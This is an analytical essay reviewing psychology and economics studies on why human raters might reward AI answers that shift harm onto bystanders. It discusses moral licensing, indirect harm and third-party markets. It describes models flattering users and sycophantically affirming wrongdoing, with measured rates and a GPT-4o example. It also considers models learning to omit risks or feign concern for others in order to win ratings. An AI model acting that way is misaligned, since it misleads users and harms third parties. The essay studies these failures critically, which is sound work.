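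Not all loopholes harm bystanders, either. *Loopholes*, a later paper, opens with a scene from the Russian revolution of 1917, in which officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of several thousand mill-workers. The riders formed a line as ordered, then kept still while the marchers ducked under the horses. People who admire that loophole are siding with the marchers, so people who like loopholes in general don't necessarily like harming others.

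### Bending a rule or following it

The loophole studies mostly compare one kind of wrongdoing with another. When participants could also rate plain obedience, they expected it to cause less trouble than a loophole, by more than four points out of ten even in the neutral stories. This is unsurprising, because the person who decides how much trouble follows is the one whose request the loophole defeats. The café owner, by contrast, gets exactly what they asked for from the soap trick.

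*Better to Bend Than to Break* (Homan, Wanders and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the choice a rater faces, because its stories include an honest solution and a clever evasion that both help the person's own side. In one, a car company badly needs money but may not sell cars until it has completed a large amount of paperwork. An employee, James, suggests crowdfunding, selling the cars anyway, or selling memberships that come with a free car. According to the paper, Tesla once used the membership trick.

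Each of the 149 participants in the first experiment read one version and then chose four tasks for James from a list of six leadership tasks and six subordinate ones. They gave him an average of 3.00 leadership tasks when he bent the rule, 2.53 when he followed it and 2.11 when he broke it. Bending the rule clearly earned him more leadership tasks than breaking it, but its advantage over following the rule is less certain, because it is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036). An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

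The second experiment had 480 participants and a similar story about electric bicycles. This time, people rated how strongly they would endorse the employee for leadership roles, each described in a competitive and a cooperative setting. One role was leading a political party, either in fierce debates with other parties or in negotiating a compromise with them.

| Support as a leader (1–7) | Followed the rule | Bent the rule | Broke the rule |
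|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive settings | 4.52 | 4.81 | 3.80 |
| Cooperative settings | 5.29 | 4.37 | 2.99 |

Averaged over competitive and cooperative settings, people preferred the employee who followed the rule. The rule bender was ahead by 0.29 in competitive settings, which is only just significant on a two-sided test, and behind by 0.92 in cooperative ones. Homan and colleagues describe both differences as slight, but the second is about three times the first.

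The overall preference for following the rule favours the monthly collector over the soap trick, but the setting could change that. If a request describes a café struggling against ruthless rivals, a rater may think more competitively and see bending the rules as more of an asset. The experiments were about leaders, though, and people who want a tough negotiator on their side may not want the same toughness in advice to a stranger.

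Ingenuity may also have had little to do with the rule bender's appeal. In the first experiment, the conclusions stayed the same when the researchers controlled for how creative James seemed. Homan and colleagues explain the results by dominance, the impression that someone will use force or pressure to get their way, and prestige, the respect that people freely give. Participants saw the rule bender as more dominant than the rule follower and far more prestigious than the rule breaker. The researchers suggest that people lose less prestige by bending a rule than by breaking it, partly because nobody can punish them for bending it. If raters think this way, they may like an answer that pushes risk onto bystanders because the rules technically allow it, and the cleverness of the loophole could make no difference.

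Nobody in the paper's story is harmed by the company's skipped paperwork. The researchers assume that rule benders assert themselves without harming the group, but they warn that a liking for rule benders could endanger organisations and society. Participants might have been less impressed if they had read about someone harmed by the missing paperwork.

### What people would do themselves

The clearest evidence that people don't favor harmful ingenuity comes from what they choose for themselves. The psychologist Hansika Kapoor gives an everyday example of it in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Creative misbehavior* (2019). Someone who has forgotten their partner's birthday passes a cemetery late at night and takes a bouquet of roses from a recent grave. The solution is original and makes the partner happy, but it harms a grieving family.

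In an earlier study (2015), Kapoor gave participants social problems of this kind, such as losing a book borrowed from a friend. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues report that participants chose whether they would most likely use a neutral solution, a creative positive one, or a creative negative one in real life. They chose the creative negative solutions least often. People with stronger psychopathic traits chose them more often, while people with stronger narcissistic traits leaned towards the creative positive ones.

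Kapoor's design includes an ingenious solution that hurts nobody, which most of the other experiments leave out. For instance, the café might find a biodiesel maker who collects used oil for free. A rater who likes clever answers can choose that one without harming the neighbours, so a liking for ingenuity favours harming bystanders only when the harmful answer is the cleverest on offer. Since raters usually see just a few answers, that could happen often or rarely, depending on what the model writes.

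Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues found a similar reluctance in data from two of their earlier studies, in which participants had invented creative acts of revenge. Only 18.7% of 107 people in one study and about 7% of 79 in the other said they would carry out their ideas in real life. In the larger group, those who said no had scored higher for malevolent creativity than those who said yes. People may enjoy inventing an elaborate revenge because they don't have to carry it out.

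These answers may make people look better than they are. Few participants want to tell a researcher that they would deceive a friend, and Kapoor suspected that the narcissistic participants were feigning both goodness and creativity. People choosing for themselves also face consequences that raters do not. Someone who takes flowers from a grave risks being caught and may feel guilty afterwards, but a rater who prefers the soap trick doesn't have to pour anything down the drain or face the neighbours.

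## Moral licensing: does doing good for one person excuse harm to another?

The soap trick harms the neighbours but helps the café owner, and a rater might feel that the help makes up for some of the harm. Psychologists study something similar called moral licensing, in which people use earlier good conduct to excuse a later wrong.

Moral licensing covers two claims. In self-licensing, people who have done something good allow themselves to behave a little worse afterwards. In observer licensing, people judge someone else's wrongdoing less harshly because that person has done good before. Observer licensing is the relevant claim here because raters judge a model's answers, not their own behavior. However, most of the research is about self-licensing, and so are the well-known failures to replicate it.

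### People who excuse themselves

Research on moral licensing began with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In its first study, one group of Princeton students said whether they agreed with five sexist statements about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart. A second group judged milder versions about "some women", and a third judged no statements. All 200 students then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to negotiate with builders, and said whether the job suited a man or a woman better.

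The statements about most women were easier to reject, so they gave students a better chance to show that they weren't sexist. Men who judged these statements then leaned further towards hiring a man, averaging 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Men who judged the milder statements averaged 4.4, and men who judged none averaged 4.6. The women's answers hardly differed between the groups. In a second study, students who could pick an outstanding woman or Black applicant for one job were more likely to favour a man or a White person for the next.

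Hundreds of papers followed. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, put the average effect at d = 0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation, and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. This gap suggests that null results often go unpublished, which makes the published average too high. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, report that one statistical correction for this bias reduces the estimate to 0.18 and another reduces it to −0.05, which would be a tiny effect in the opposite direction.

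Direct replications have mostly failed or found much smaller effects. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, an earlier paper by the same team as *A meta-analytic review*, did not reproduce another well-known result, that writing about one's own good traits reduces donations to charity. The last of the three attempts had 940 participants. A multi-site replication of the cement-company study found licensing in both sexes, but at d = 0.14, compared with 0.87 among the men in the original. When Xiao and colleagues repeated Monin and Miller's second study with 932 people, the effect was close to zero for race. For gender it was reversed, and people who had been able to choose an outstanding woman were then less inclined to favour a man.

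Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test in *Moral Licensing*. They drew 22 studies at random from those that could run online and repeated each with two and a half times as many people. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only 8% of the replications (two findings out of 25), and one of those two was only marginally significant. Another 20% showed the opposite pattern, moral consistency, in which people who have done good go on to do more of it. Most of the original studies were also too small. Half had less than a 59% chance of detecting an effect even as large as the one they reported.

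*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the failures to find the effect. The researchers suspected that people license themselves mainly in front of others, because a good reputation makes small lapses easier to excuse, and that online studies miss the effect because nobody is watching. They combined 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, and grouped the results by whether anyone could see what participants did.

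| Were participants observed? | Number of effects | Average effect (g) | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 11 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Partly, or unclear | 38 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| No | 70 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The effect size g is d with a small adjustment for sample size. The difference between the first row and the last is large, but the first row includes only 546 people, and the corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The experiments also differed in many other ways. Self-licensing in front of an audience is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but there is little evidence left that people do it in private.

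This makes it less worrying that a rater who has just marked down a plainly harmful answer might feel entitled to approve a doubtful one. Raters who work alone at a screen are unobserved, and the corrected effect in that condition is about zero. The finding also hints that observer licensing is real. If people behave worse when others are watching, they may be counting on the observers to be lenient.

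### People who excuse others

Fewer studies have tested that leniency directly, but the effects they report are larger. Ran, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, gave 355 students at Peking University a story about Li, who hacks into other players' accounts in online games, tampers with their data and gives some of the accounts to friends. Half the students first read that Li had run online campaigns raising nearly 800,000 yuan for earthquake victims.

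Students who knew about the campaigns condemned Li less (4.75 out of 7) than students who did not (5.85). The difference was 1.41 standard deviations, more than four times the uncorrected average for self-licensing. A second study with 170 students found a similar gap. Some of this leniency is hardly a bias, because the condemnation scale includes questions such as how moral Li is, and someone who raises money for earthquake victims has given evidence of being fairly moral. But Ran and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the questions about the hacking separately. The larger limitation is that they tested only one wrong and one good deed, with students from one university.

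*Moral self-licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes two proposed mechanisms for such leniency, moral credits and moral credentials. With credits, good deeds offset bad ones, so observers may still regard the hacking as wrong but weigh the earthquake money against it. With credentials, a good record changes how observers interpret the act itself. For example, if a manager who has campaigned against sexual harassment compliments a colleague on her dress, people who know about the campaign may take the remark as friendly, while people who don't may suspect harassment.

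Ran and colleagues conclude that Li benefited from credits, because even students who knew about the charity work rated the hacking above the midpoint of the condemnation scale. That shows only that these students still thought the hacking was wrong. Knowing about the charity work could also have made it seem less wrong to them. The story was also a poor test of credentials, because stealing accounts to give to friends is hard to see as innocent.

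Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, found in a pilot study that good deeds made people more forgiving of later wrongs. They then tested whether it matters if the good deed and the wrong belong to the same area of life. Their first study used blatant wrongs, and the second added ambiguous ones, such as behaviour that might or might not be sexual harassment.

| | Good deed in a different area (fighting teenage drug use) | Good deed in the same area (fighting sexual harassment) |
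|---|---|---|
| Blatant harassment | Observers excused it | Observers didn't excuse it, because it looked hypocritical |
| Possible harassment | Observers excused it without seeing it differently | Observers excused it and saw it differently |

The bottom right cell shows the effect of moral credentials, and the left-hand column looks like the effect of moral credits. The top right cell shows that a good record can fail to excuse harm at all. Someone who fights harassment and then plainly harasses a colleague has broken a standard they preached to others. These results come from one paper, and no large replication is known. The domain rule hasn't appeared in self-licensing, where Rotella and colleagues found no reliable difference between good deeds in the same domain and in a different one.

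### What could a helpful answer earn?

Li raised the money and stole the accounts on separate occasions, whereas the soap trick helps the owner and harms the neighbours in one piece of advice. A rater would have to split the answer into a good deed and a wrong, then weigh them against each other. People may well do this, but none of these experiments tested it.

Even if raters keep such accounts, helping the café owner may count for little. Johnson and Ahn, in *Principles of moral accounting*, ran nine studies on how people judge a mix of good and bad acts. For example, people assign less blame to someone who drops litter and then picks up the same amount, but they still assign some. Picking up twice as much makes little further difference. A good act counts for more when it offsets a similar harm and when it comes after the wrong rather than before it.

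Saving the owner money does nothing about a flooded basement, so by these principles it should do little to offset the harm, and a bigger saving should hardly help. Advising the owner to pay for regular cleaning of the shared drain should earn an answer much more forgiveness, and the answer would deserve it, because the owner would then bear more of the cost.

An assistant is also meant to help people. *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (2024) states its main finding in its title, and if that finding extends to chatbots, ordinary helpfulness may earn no credit.

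Licensing alone also can't explain why a rater would pick the soap trick. The monthly collector helps the owner too, so it should earn about the same credit, and it has no harm to excuse. Licensing could shrink the penalty for harming the neighbours, but the trick would still need some other advantage, such as being cheaper or cleverer, to beat an honest answer.

Credentials may be the more realistic danger. An answer could urge the owner to be considerate to everyone on the drain, then recommend the soap trick. A rater who knows that the fat will set further along would probably find this hypocritical. But many raters won't know, so the trick will be ambiguous to them, and Effron and Monin found that a good record in the same area makes an ambiguous act look innocent. If raters responded this way, a model could learn to express concern for bystanders without protecting them. No known study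 has tested this, and a sentence of concern is much weaker evidence of good character than a campaign against harassment.

In a long conversation, a user who has received twenty careful, honest replies may also read the twenty-first more charitably than a paid rater who sees only that reply.

### Licensing or halo?

The thief and the programmers in the experiments on creative wrongdoing had done nothing good that could excuse them, yet participants still judged the ingenious versions somewhat less harshly. A halo effect can explain this, but licensing can't, because ingenuity is a sign of competence rather than a good deed. The halo account also fits the café better, because it predicts that a clever harmful answer will be rated higher than a dull one that is just as helpful. It is simpler too, since it doesn't require raters to weigh a separate good deed against the harm, but the evidence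 for the pattern it explains is thin.

The two accounts overlap. Observer licensing could be a halo around a person's good character, and Johnson and Ahn found that impressions of character explained many of their results. However, a simple halo doesn't predict the hypocrisy effect. Someone who fights sexual harassment presumably seems as good a person as someone who fights drug use, but only the second got leniency for blatant harassment. For rating, it matters whether the leniency comes from signs of cleverness or signs of goodness.

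An experiment could separate them by comparing two answers that save the owner the same amount. One is the soap trick, and the other tells the owner to tip the oil down the sink after closing. Each answer would have a harmless version, in which the building has a trap that catches the fat before it reaches the shared drain, and a harmful version, in which there is no trap. The drop in ratings from the harmless version to the harmful one would show how much raters penalise the harm to the neighbours. The researchers could then add other features and see whether the drop gets smaller.

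| Change to the answer | If ingenuity creates a halo | If raters license the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It is clever instead of dull | Smaller drop | Same drop |
| It also suggests giving unsold food to a shelter | Same drop | Smaller drop |
| It also urges consideration for the neighbours | Same drop | Smaller drop if the harm is doubtful, but not if it is blatant |

The first row is the most useful for RLHF. If raters excuse the dull answer as readily as the clever one, ingenuity doesn't explain their leniency. That result alone wouldn't establish licensing, though, because raters who never thought about the neighbours would also treat the two answers alike. The shelter suggestion tests for licensing itself by adding a good deed unrelated to oil or cleverness.

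However, raters may see ingenuity as a sign of effort on the owner's behalf, and so as a kind of good deed. To control for this, researchers could include a third harmful answer that is long, painstaking and completely unoriginal. If ratings dropped only slightly for every answer, whatever the researchers added, raters would be giving the neighbours little weight or not thinking of them at all.

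## Harm done indirectly or spread thinly: do people notice who pays?

The soap trick's risk to the neighbours is easy to overlook and to discount. The model only gives advice, the owner does the pouring, and the flood is an unwanted side effect that may never happen.

Researchers can test whether people missed a harm or saw it and didn't care by telling them about it plainly. People who had missed it should then judge the act more harshly, while people who didn't care should not change their minds. Most experiments on indirect harm state the harm from the start, so they mainly measure how much people care once they know about it.

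### Selling the rights to a cancer drug

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which then raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Merck kept making the drugs, and it probably foresaw the increase and shared in the profit. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) used a simplified version of the case to test whether people judge a company more leniently when another company does the harm.

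In the first experiment, 150 people read about company X, which sold a cancer pill for $3. One group read that X raised the price to $9. Another group read that X sold the rights to company Y, which raised the price to $15. People judged X less unethical when it sold the rights, although patients paid more in that case. A third group compared both cases and tended to say that selling the rights was worse. The researchers found the same reversal in stories about toxic land and a coal plant.

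| Story | X does the harm (1–10) | X sells to Y, which does more harm (1–10) | Both cases compared (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug price: $9 or $15 a pill | 6.85 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| Homes on toxic land: 40% of the clean-up or none | 7.09 | 5.80 | 1.17 |
| Coal plant: 25% or 75% more pollution | 6.92 | 5.21 | 2.81 |

Higher numbers in the two middle columns mean people judged X more unethical. A positive number in the last column means they thought the sale was worse.

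Max Bazerman, who co-wrote the paper, later called this leniency "indirect blindness" in a book with Ann Tenbrunsel. City Ethics' *Blind Spots VII* quotes their definition, a tendency "not to notice unethical actions" when people get others to carry them out. But the participants had read exactly what the patients would pay, so they knew about the harm, and if they missed anything, it was company X's part in it.

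Some of the leniency could be reasonable, since X might not have known what Y would do. Paharia and colleagues checked this with 518 people in Kentucky, and this time the price rose to $9 in every version. People rated X at 7.45 when it raised the price itself and 5.85 when it sold the rights. The rating was 6.35 when they read that X knew about the coming increase, and 6.62 when Y merely sold the pill on X's behalf under a contract that fixed the price. About half of the gap remained even when X had full knowledge and control.

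Another experiment comes closer to testing what people overlook. Some participants read that X might have sold the drug to avoid bad press before they rated X, and others read this only afterwards. Those who read it first rated X at 5.42, compared with 4.40 for those who read it afterwards and 6.36 for people who read about a direct price rise. Suggesting the motive first closed about half the gap between the indirect sale and the direct price rise. Both groups thought the motive had probably influenced X to a similar degree (6.60 and 5.98 out of 10), so people found it plausible once someone mentioned it but hadn't taken it into account on their own. Some of those who read it first may also have taken the sentence as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

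A chatbot is further from the harm than company X was, because it can't make the café owner pour anything. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) distinguishes people who decide on an act from people who carry it out, and argues that observers have good reason to blame those who carry it out too, since they know what they are doing and directly cause the result. The café owner both decides on the act and carries it out. A rater who thinks of the flood may therefore blame the owner for it and not lower the answer's score. Paharia and colleagues suggest that people may treat blame as a fixed quantity to divide among those involved, in which case blaming the owner more would mean blaming the advice less.

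### One at a time or side by side

The reversals in the table come from the difference between separate evaluation, in which people judge one option alone, and joint evaluation, in which they judge two together. Paharia and colleagues cite an older example from Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for a like-new one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they can compare it with another number.

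The drug stories seem to work the same way. A reader who sees only the sale can't easily tell how bad a $15 price is, but can easily see that another company set it. Next to a price of $9, $15 looks high, and the reader judges by the size of the harm.

Joint evaluation doesn't always favour the fairer option, though. In a 1994 study by Bazerman and colleagues, MBA students considered two job offers. One paid $75,000, the same as their classmates would get, and the other paid $85,000 while their classmates got $95,000. Students were more willing to accept the equal pay when they saw one offer at a time, but more willing to take the higher salary when they saw both, even though it seemed less fair. Seeing both options gives more weight to whatever is easy to compare between them, which here was the student's own income.

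In the café's case, raters can probably compare what the owner pays most easily, a monthly fee in one answer and the price of some dish soap in the other. If neither answer mentions the shared drain, seeing them side by side could make the soap trick look better than it would alone. In the malware study, people were less lenient towards the ingenious version when they considered both, but those stories described the damage.

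Paharia and colleagues also asked 43 people to rate all four versions of the story in which the price always rose to $9. They were still more lenient when X simply sold the rights (4.56, against 5.92 when X raised the price itself), but not when they read that X knew about the increase (5.77) or controlled it (5.76). The researchers conclude that people who compare cases excuse indirect harm only when it leaves doubt about what the company knew or controlled. That is plausible, but the sample was small. By a rough calculation, it could have missed a true gap of almost a point, which is as large as the gap that remained among the Kentucky participants when X had full control.

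In the last experiment, 743 people said how likely they themselves would be to hire a cleaner for less than the $8 minimum wage, either directly for $7 an hour or through a firm that charged $6.50. Among people who saw only one option, those shown the firm were slightly more willing to hire (3.61 against 3.05 out of 10, p = 0.06), perhaps partly because it was cheaper. People who saw both options preferred to hire the cleaner directly (3.92 against 3.44).

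Most of that reversal came from the direct option. When people saw both options, they were only slightly less willing to use the firm but clearly more willing to underpay a cleaner themselves. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this increase was unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004). Seven dollars probably seemed more acceptable next to $6.50. Likewise, a rater who sees the soap trick beside advice to pour the oil straight down the sink could judge the trick to be the considerate choice.

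*Moral Choice When Harming Is Unavoidable*, which reports six studies with 2,152 participants, similarly found that people strongly prefer to avoid a harmful act when they can, but are much less reluctant to commit one when every option does some harm. The neighbours are therefore safest when one answer is harmless, like the monthly collector, and the rater knows that the other isn't.

### Harm as a side effect

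Some harms are indirect even though nobody else carries them out. Royzman and Baron found in *The preference for indirect harm* (2002) that people judge an action less wrong if the damage is only a by-product of it. Ziano, Wang and colleagues reused two of their stories in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (2021). In one, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver, which is against the rules. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In the other, a zookeeper can fight a parasite by poisoning either the parasite or the animals it breeds in. Five species die out either way.

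Participants saw both options together and said which was worse. Royzman and Baron's 54 participants clearly tended to judge the direct option worse (d = 0.70). The tendency was weaker in the larger of the two replications, which had 314 American participants (d = 0.24 for the liver scenario and 0.36 for the zoo scenario). Ziano and colleagues give overall estimates of about 0.46, but these include the original study. The published averages for the Americans imply that about 55% thought the two liver options equally wrong, 30% thought the direct one worse and 15% thought the indirect one worse.

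Comparison therefore doesn't remove all leniency towards indirect harm, even when people know that the outcomes are the same. The harms in the liver and zoo stories were equal, so a mild preference for the indirect one could still show, whereas in the drug stories one harm was plainly large enough to outweigh the indirectness. The soap trick does more harm than the collector, so a rater who knows about the drain should respond more like the people in the drug stories who compared $9 with $15.

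A flood from the café's oil would be a by-product too. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, looked for the same leniency in areas beyond violence, such as property and group loyalty, and report by-product effects there too. They also found that people judged omissions less wrong than actions for all twelve offences they examined. If an answer recommends the soap trick without mentioning the shared drain, a rater who knows about the drain may penalise the missing warning less than a false statement that the drain is safe.

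### Markets where everyone can see the victim

The best evidence that people care about bystanders comes from economics. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up laboratory markets in which buyers could pay more for a product that didn't hurt anyone. In the design described in an earlier working paper with the same title (Bartling and Weber, 2013), each market had six sellers, five buyers and five third parties, who could neither buy nor sell. Everyone started each of 24 rounds with 100 points. Sellers chose which of two products to offer and at what price, and each buyer could then buy one product.

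| Points | Fair product | Unfair product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | 10 | 0 |
| Value to the buyer | 50 | 50 |
| Loss to a third party | 0 | 60 |
| Total gain from a sale | 40 | −10 |

The points were worth real money, and losing 60 of them in the round that counted for payment cost a third party 15 Swiss francs. If buyers and sellers cared only about their own earnings, they would trade only the unfair product. In the basic version, run in Zurich, the fair product made up 44% of purchases, and this share stayed fairly stable. Buyers paid on average 2.7 points more for it in the first six rounds and 4.8 points more in the last six, so by the end buyers and sellers were splitting its extra cost about equally. Adding sellers lowered prices but didn't reduce the share of fair purchases.

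In Shanghai, fair products made up only 16% of purchases. Bartling, Weber and Yao found no difference between the countries when people made similar choices without any mention of buying and selling, so the Chinese participants weren't more selfish in general. In an interview in the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *Global-Thought-Leader 2015* (2015), Bartling said the countries may have different norms for market behavior, since capitalism is newer in China, but he called this a conjecture.

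Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2022), in *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*, repeated the comparison and added an eight-minute online chat before trading. They asked participants to discuss how socially appropriate it was to trade the unfair product.

| Share of purchases that were fair | Switzerland | China |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | about 50% | 15% |
| Everyone discussed it before learning their roles | 96% | 59% |
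| Everyone discussed it after learning their roles | 87% | 49% |
| Only buyers and sellers discussed it, knowing their roles | 92% | 37% |

The discussion raised the share of fair purchases even when the people who stood to lose couldn't take part. In an extra condition, participants instead spent the eight minutes writing privately about how people should behave in the market. This also raised the share of fair purchases, and in China it had much of the effect of a discussion. The participants learned nothing new about the harm from writing, so it probably changed how much weight they gave the harm. In a later experiment, the effect of discussion disappeared when people could opt out of it.

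These markets show that many people will pay to spare a stranger once they can see the harm. But about half of the purchases in Switzerland and more than four in five in China hurt someone. Those buyers knew about the harm but gave the third party too little weight to change their choice.

Paid raters might be more generous than these buyers, because they lose no money by recommending the monthly collector. But the difference between the countries suggests that how much people care about a third party depends on the role they think they are in. A rater whose job is to pick the most helpful answer for the café owner may not consider the neighbours part of that job, much as some buyers seem to have thought that third parties were not a buyer's concern.

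### Buyers who had to look

Bartling and Weber also ran versions in which buyers at first saw only the prices and could click a button to find out which products were unfair. Buyers clicked 73% of the time when this was free, but only 42% of the time when it cost one point. The share of fair products fell only slightly, from 44% to about 40% in both versions, perhaps because the people who cared about the harm looked for it. Most of those who didn't look bought the unfair product, and the researchers suggest that those who paid for the information used it to buy fair ones.

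The café's rater is in a harder position than the buyers. The buyers knew that some products hurt a third party, and they could click a button to find out which. A rater reading a request about fryer oil has no sign that there is any harm to look for. Checking would also take longer than a click, because the rater would have to find out how fat behaves in soapy water and who else uses the drain. If a charge of one point deterred many buyers from checking, a few unpaid minutes could easily deter a rater with a long queue of comparisons.

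Bartling pointed out in the same interview that an especially low price is a warning that somebody else is paying. A rater might therefore be suspicious of a way to dump oil for the price of some soap. But the soap trick seems to be cheap because it is clever, so the rater may be less suspicious of it than of a plain answer that promised free disposal. No known study has tested whether cleverness keeps raters from noticing costs to other people in this way, but if it does, raters could reward cost-shifting without being lenient towards it.

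### Small risks to many people

The third party in the market was certain to lose 60 of 100 points, whereas the café's neighbours face a small chance of a flood and would share the damage. According to Paharia and colleagues, the management scholar Thomas Jones argued in 1991 that an ethical issue seems more pressing when the harm is large, likely, immediate, close to home and concentrated on a few people. By this account, the soap trick should trouble raters much less than the unfair product troubled buyers. But Jones was proposing a theory, and the drug, liver and market experiments didn't vary how likely the harm was or how many people shared it.

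In Ziano and colleagues' study, participants who thought the direct option was worse also tended to think it more likely to cause harm, although both options led to the same result. Some people may therefore think indirect harm is less certain than it is, and so give the same risk less weight when it is indirect.

People can show restraint when harm is spread thinly. In *Sustainable Consumption*, Bartling told Le Goff about a study of Brazilian fishermen by his colleague Ernst Fehr. The men who cooperated more in a laboratory game also used nets with a wider mesh, which let young fish escape. A narrow mesh harms every other fisherman a little. But fishermen know what a narrow mesh does and suffer when others use one, while a rater may know nothing about drains and will never use this one.

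Giving a small risk little weight can be reasonable. Suppose the soap trick creates a 1% chance each year of a blockage that would cost the neighbours $5,000 in total. The expected cost is $50 a year, or $5 each for ten neighbours, and a rater might think this hardly matters next to the collector's fees. But the rater's comparison, which involves only one café, helps to train a model that could give the same advice to 1,000 cafés, and about ten of them would then block their drains each year.

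### What the rater has to work out

Side-by-side comparison protected the patients in the drug stories because both versions gave the price patients would pay. The closest equivalent for the café would be two answers that both describe what happens to the shared drain. If only the answer about the collector warns that fat will set there, the rater has to realise that the warning also applies to the soap trick. A careful reader could easily make that connection, but the mention of hot water and soap may make the problem seem solved.

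When neither answer mentions the drain, the rater has to make assumptions about it, and people's assumptions don't always favour the bystander. Danielson et al. (2024), whose five studies concern military strikes, argue that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, and so worry less about collateral damage. Raters wouldn't see the café's neighbours as enemies, but they could just as conveniently assume that the café has its own drain or that the landlord's pipes can cope.

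An answer could then score better by leaving out the risk to others. If a rater who cares about the neighbours compares two versions of the soap trick, and only one mentions that it may flood them, the rater may well prefer the other because it seems safer, even though it carries the same risk.

Researchers could measure how much of the problem is ignorance by showing raters the collector and the soap trick, with or without a neutral sentence above both answers saying that the drain is shared and that the fat will set in it. Rating forms could ask for the same information. If 60% of raters chose the trick without the sentence and 20% chose it with the sentence, most of the choices made without it would have come from not seeing the harm. The 20% who chose the trick after reading the sentence would have done so despite seeing the harm.

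## Advice that sides with the user against someone else

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chat models take the user's side, then tested how people react to answers that do. Their paper in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, provides the closest evidence on how people rate AI answers that favour them at someone else's expense, since the participants in the drug-price and market experiments weren't rating AI advice.

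Social sycophancy occurs when a model affirms the user's actions, point of view or self-image, and it can occur even when the model disagrees with what the user wrote. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model contradicts the user but probably tells them what they hoped to hear.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and counts accepting the user's framing as one form of it. If the café owner asked which soap is best for washing fryer oil down the drain, an answer that only named a brand would accept the framing. The eight models tested accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers to personal questions, compared with 60% for people.

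### How often models take the user's side

For the Science paper, the researchers gave 11 models three sets of text. They measured the action endorsement rate, which is the number of answers that explicitly affirm what the user did or plans to do, divided by the number that explicitly affirm or object to it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified most of the answers. For the conflicts from Reddit, a discussion website, the researchers only asked the models whether the user was in the wrong.

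| Set of text | Contents | People who affirmed | Models that affirmed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 3,027 personal questions | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit conflicts | 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Problematic actions | 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as faking a signature | not measured | 47% |

The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This figure is a gap in percentage points, and the gap is 48 points for general advice in the paper's breakdown. In relative terms, the models affirmed users more than twice as often.

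In one of the Reddit conflicts, a visitor to a park without bins had hung bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. A Reddit user answered that it was, because visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Somebody else had to take the bags down, and hanging them there would have been much less attractive if the visitor had needed to come back and remove them.

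Unlike the soap trick, hanging a bag on a branch takes little ingenuity. GPT-4o was also excusing something the user had already done, whereas the soap trick was the model's own suggestion.

The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the answers. A preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the full counts. On general advice, the researchers set aside between 57% and 86% of each model's answers, and 68% of people's, because they took no explicit position. Counting every answer gives a different picture:

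| General advice, share of all answers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirmed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly objected to it | 19% | 3% |
| Took no explicit position | 68% | 72% |

The models' lack of objections therefore contributes slightly more to the gap than their extra praise does. It is probably also worse for bystanders, because an answer can leave the neighbours unprotected without praising the owner.

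The same recount makes the figure for problematic actions less alarming. The models explicitly affirmed about one in ten of these statements, objected to slightly more, and took no clear position on the rest. Many of the statements also describe harm mainly to the user, such as heavy smoking, rather than to third parties.

### Were the human judges too harsh?

The figure for people in the Reddit conflicts had to be 0% because the researchers chose posts whose top comment blamed the author. Other readers may have disagreed with that comment. Shaoshuai Meng raised a broader objection in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert replies may not reflect real social life, in which people flatter each other too.

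Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026) that no single human baseline is right, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. Their own baseline came from people "with no personal stake" in the conflict, and they report that judgments from online crowdworkers led to the same conclusion.

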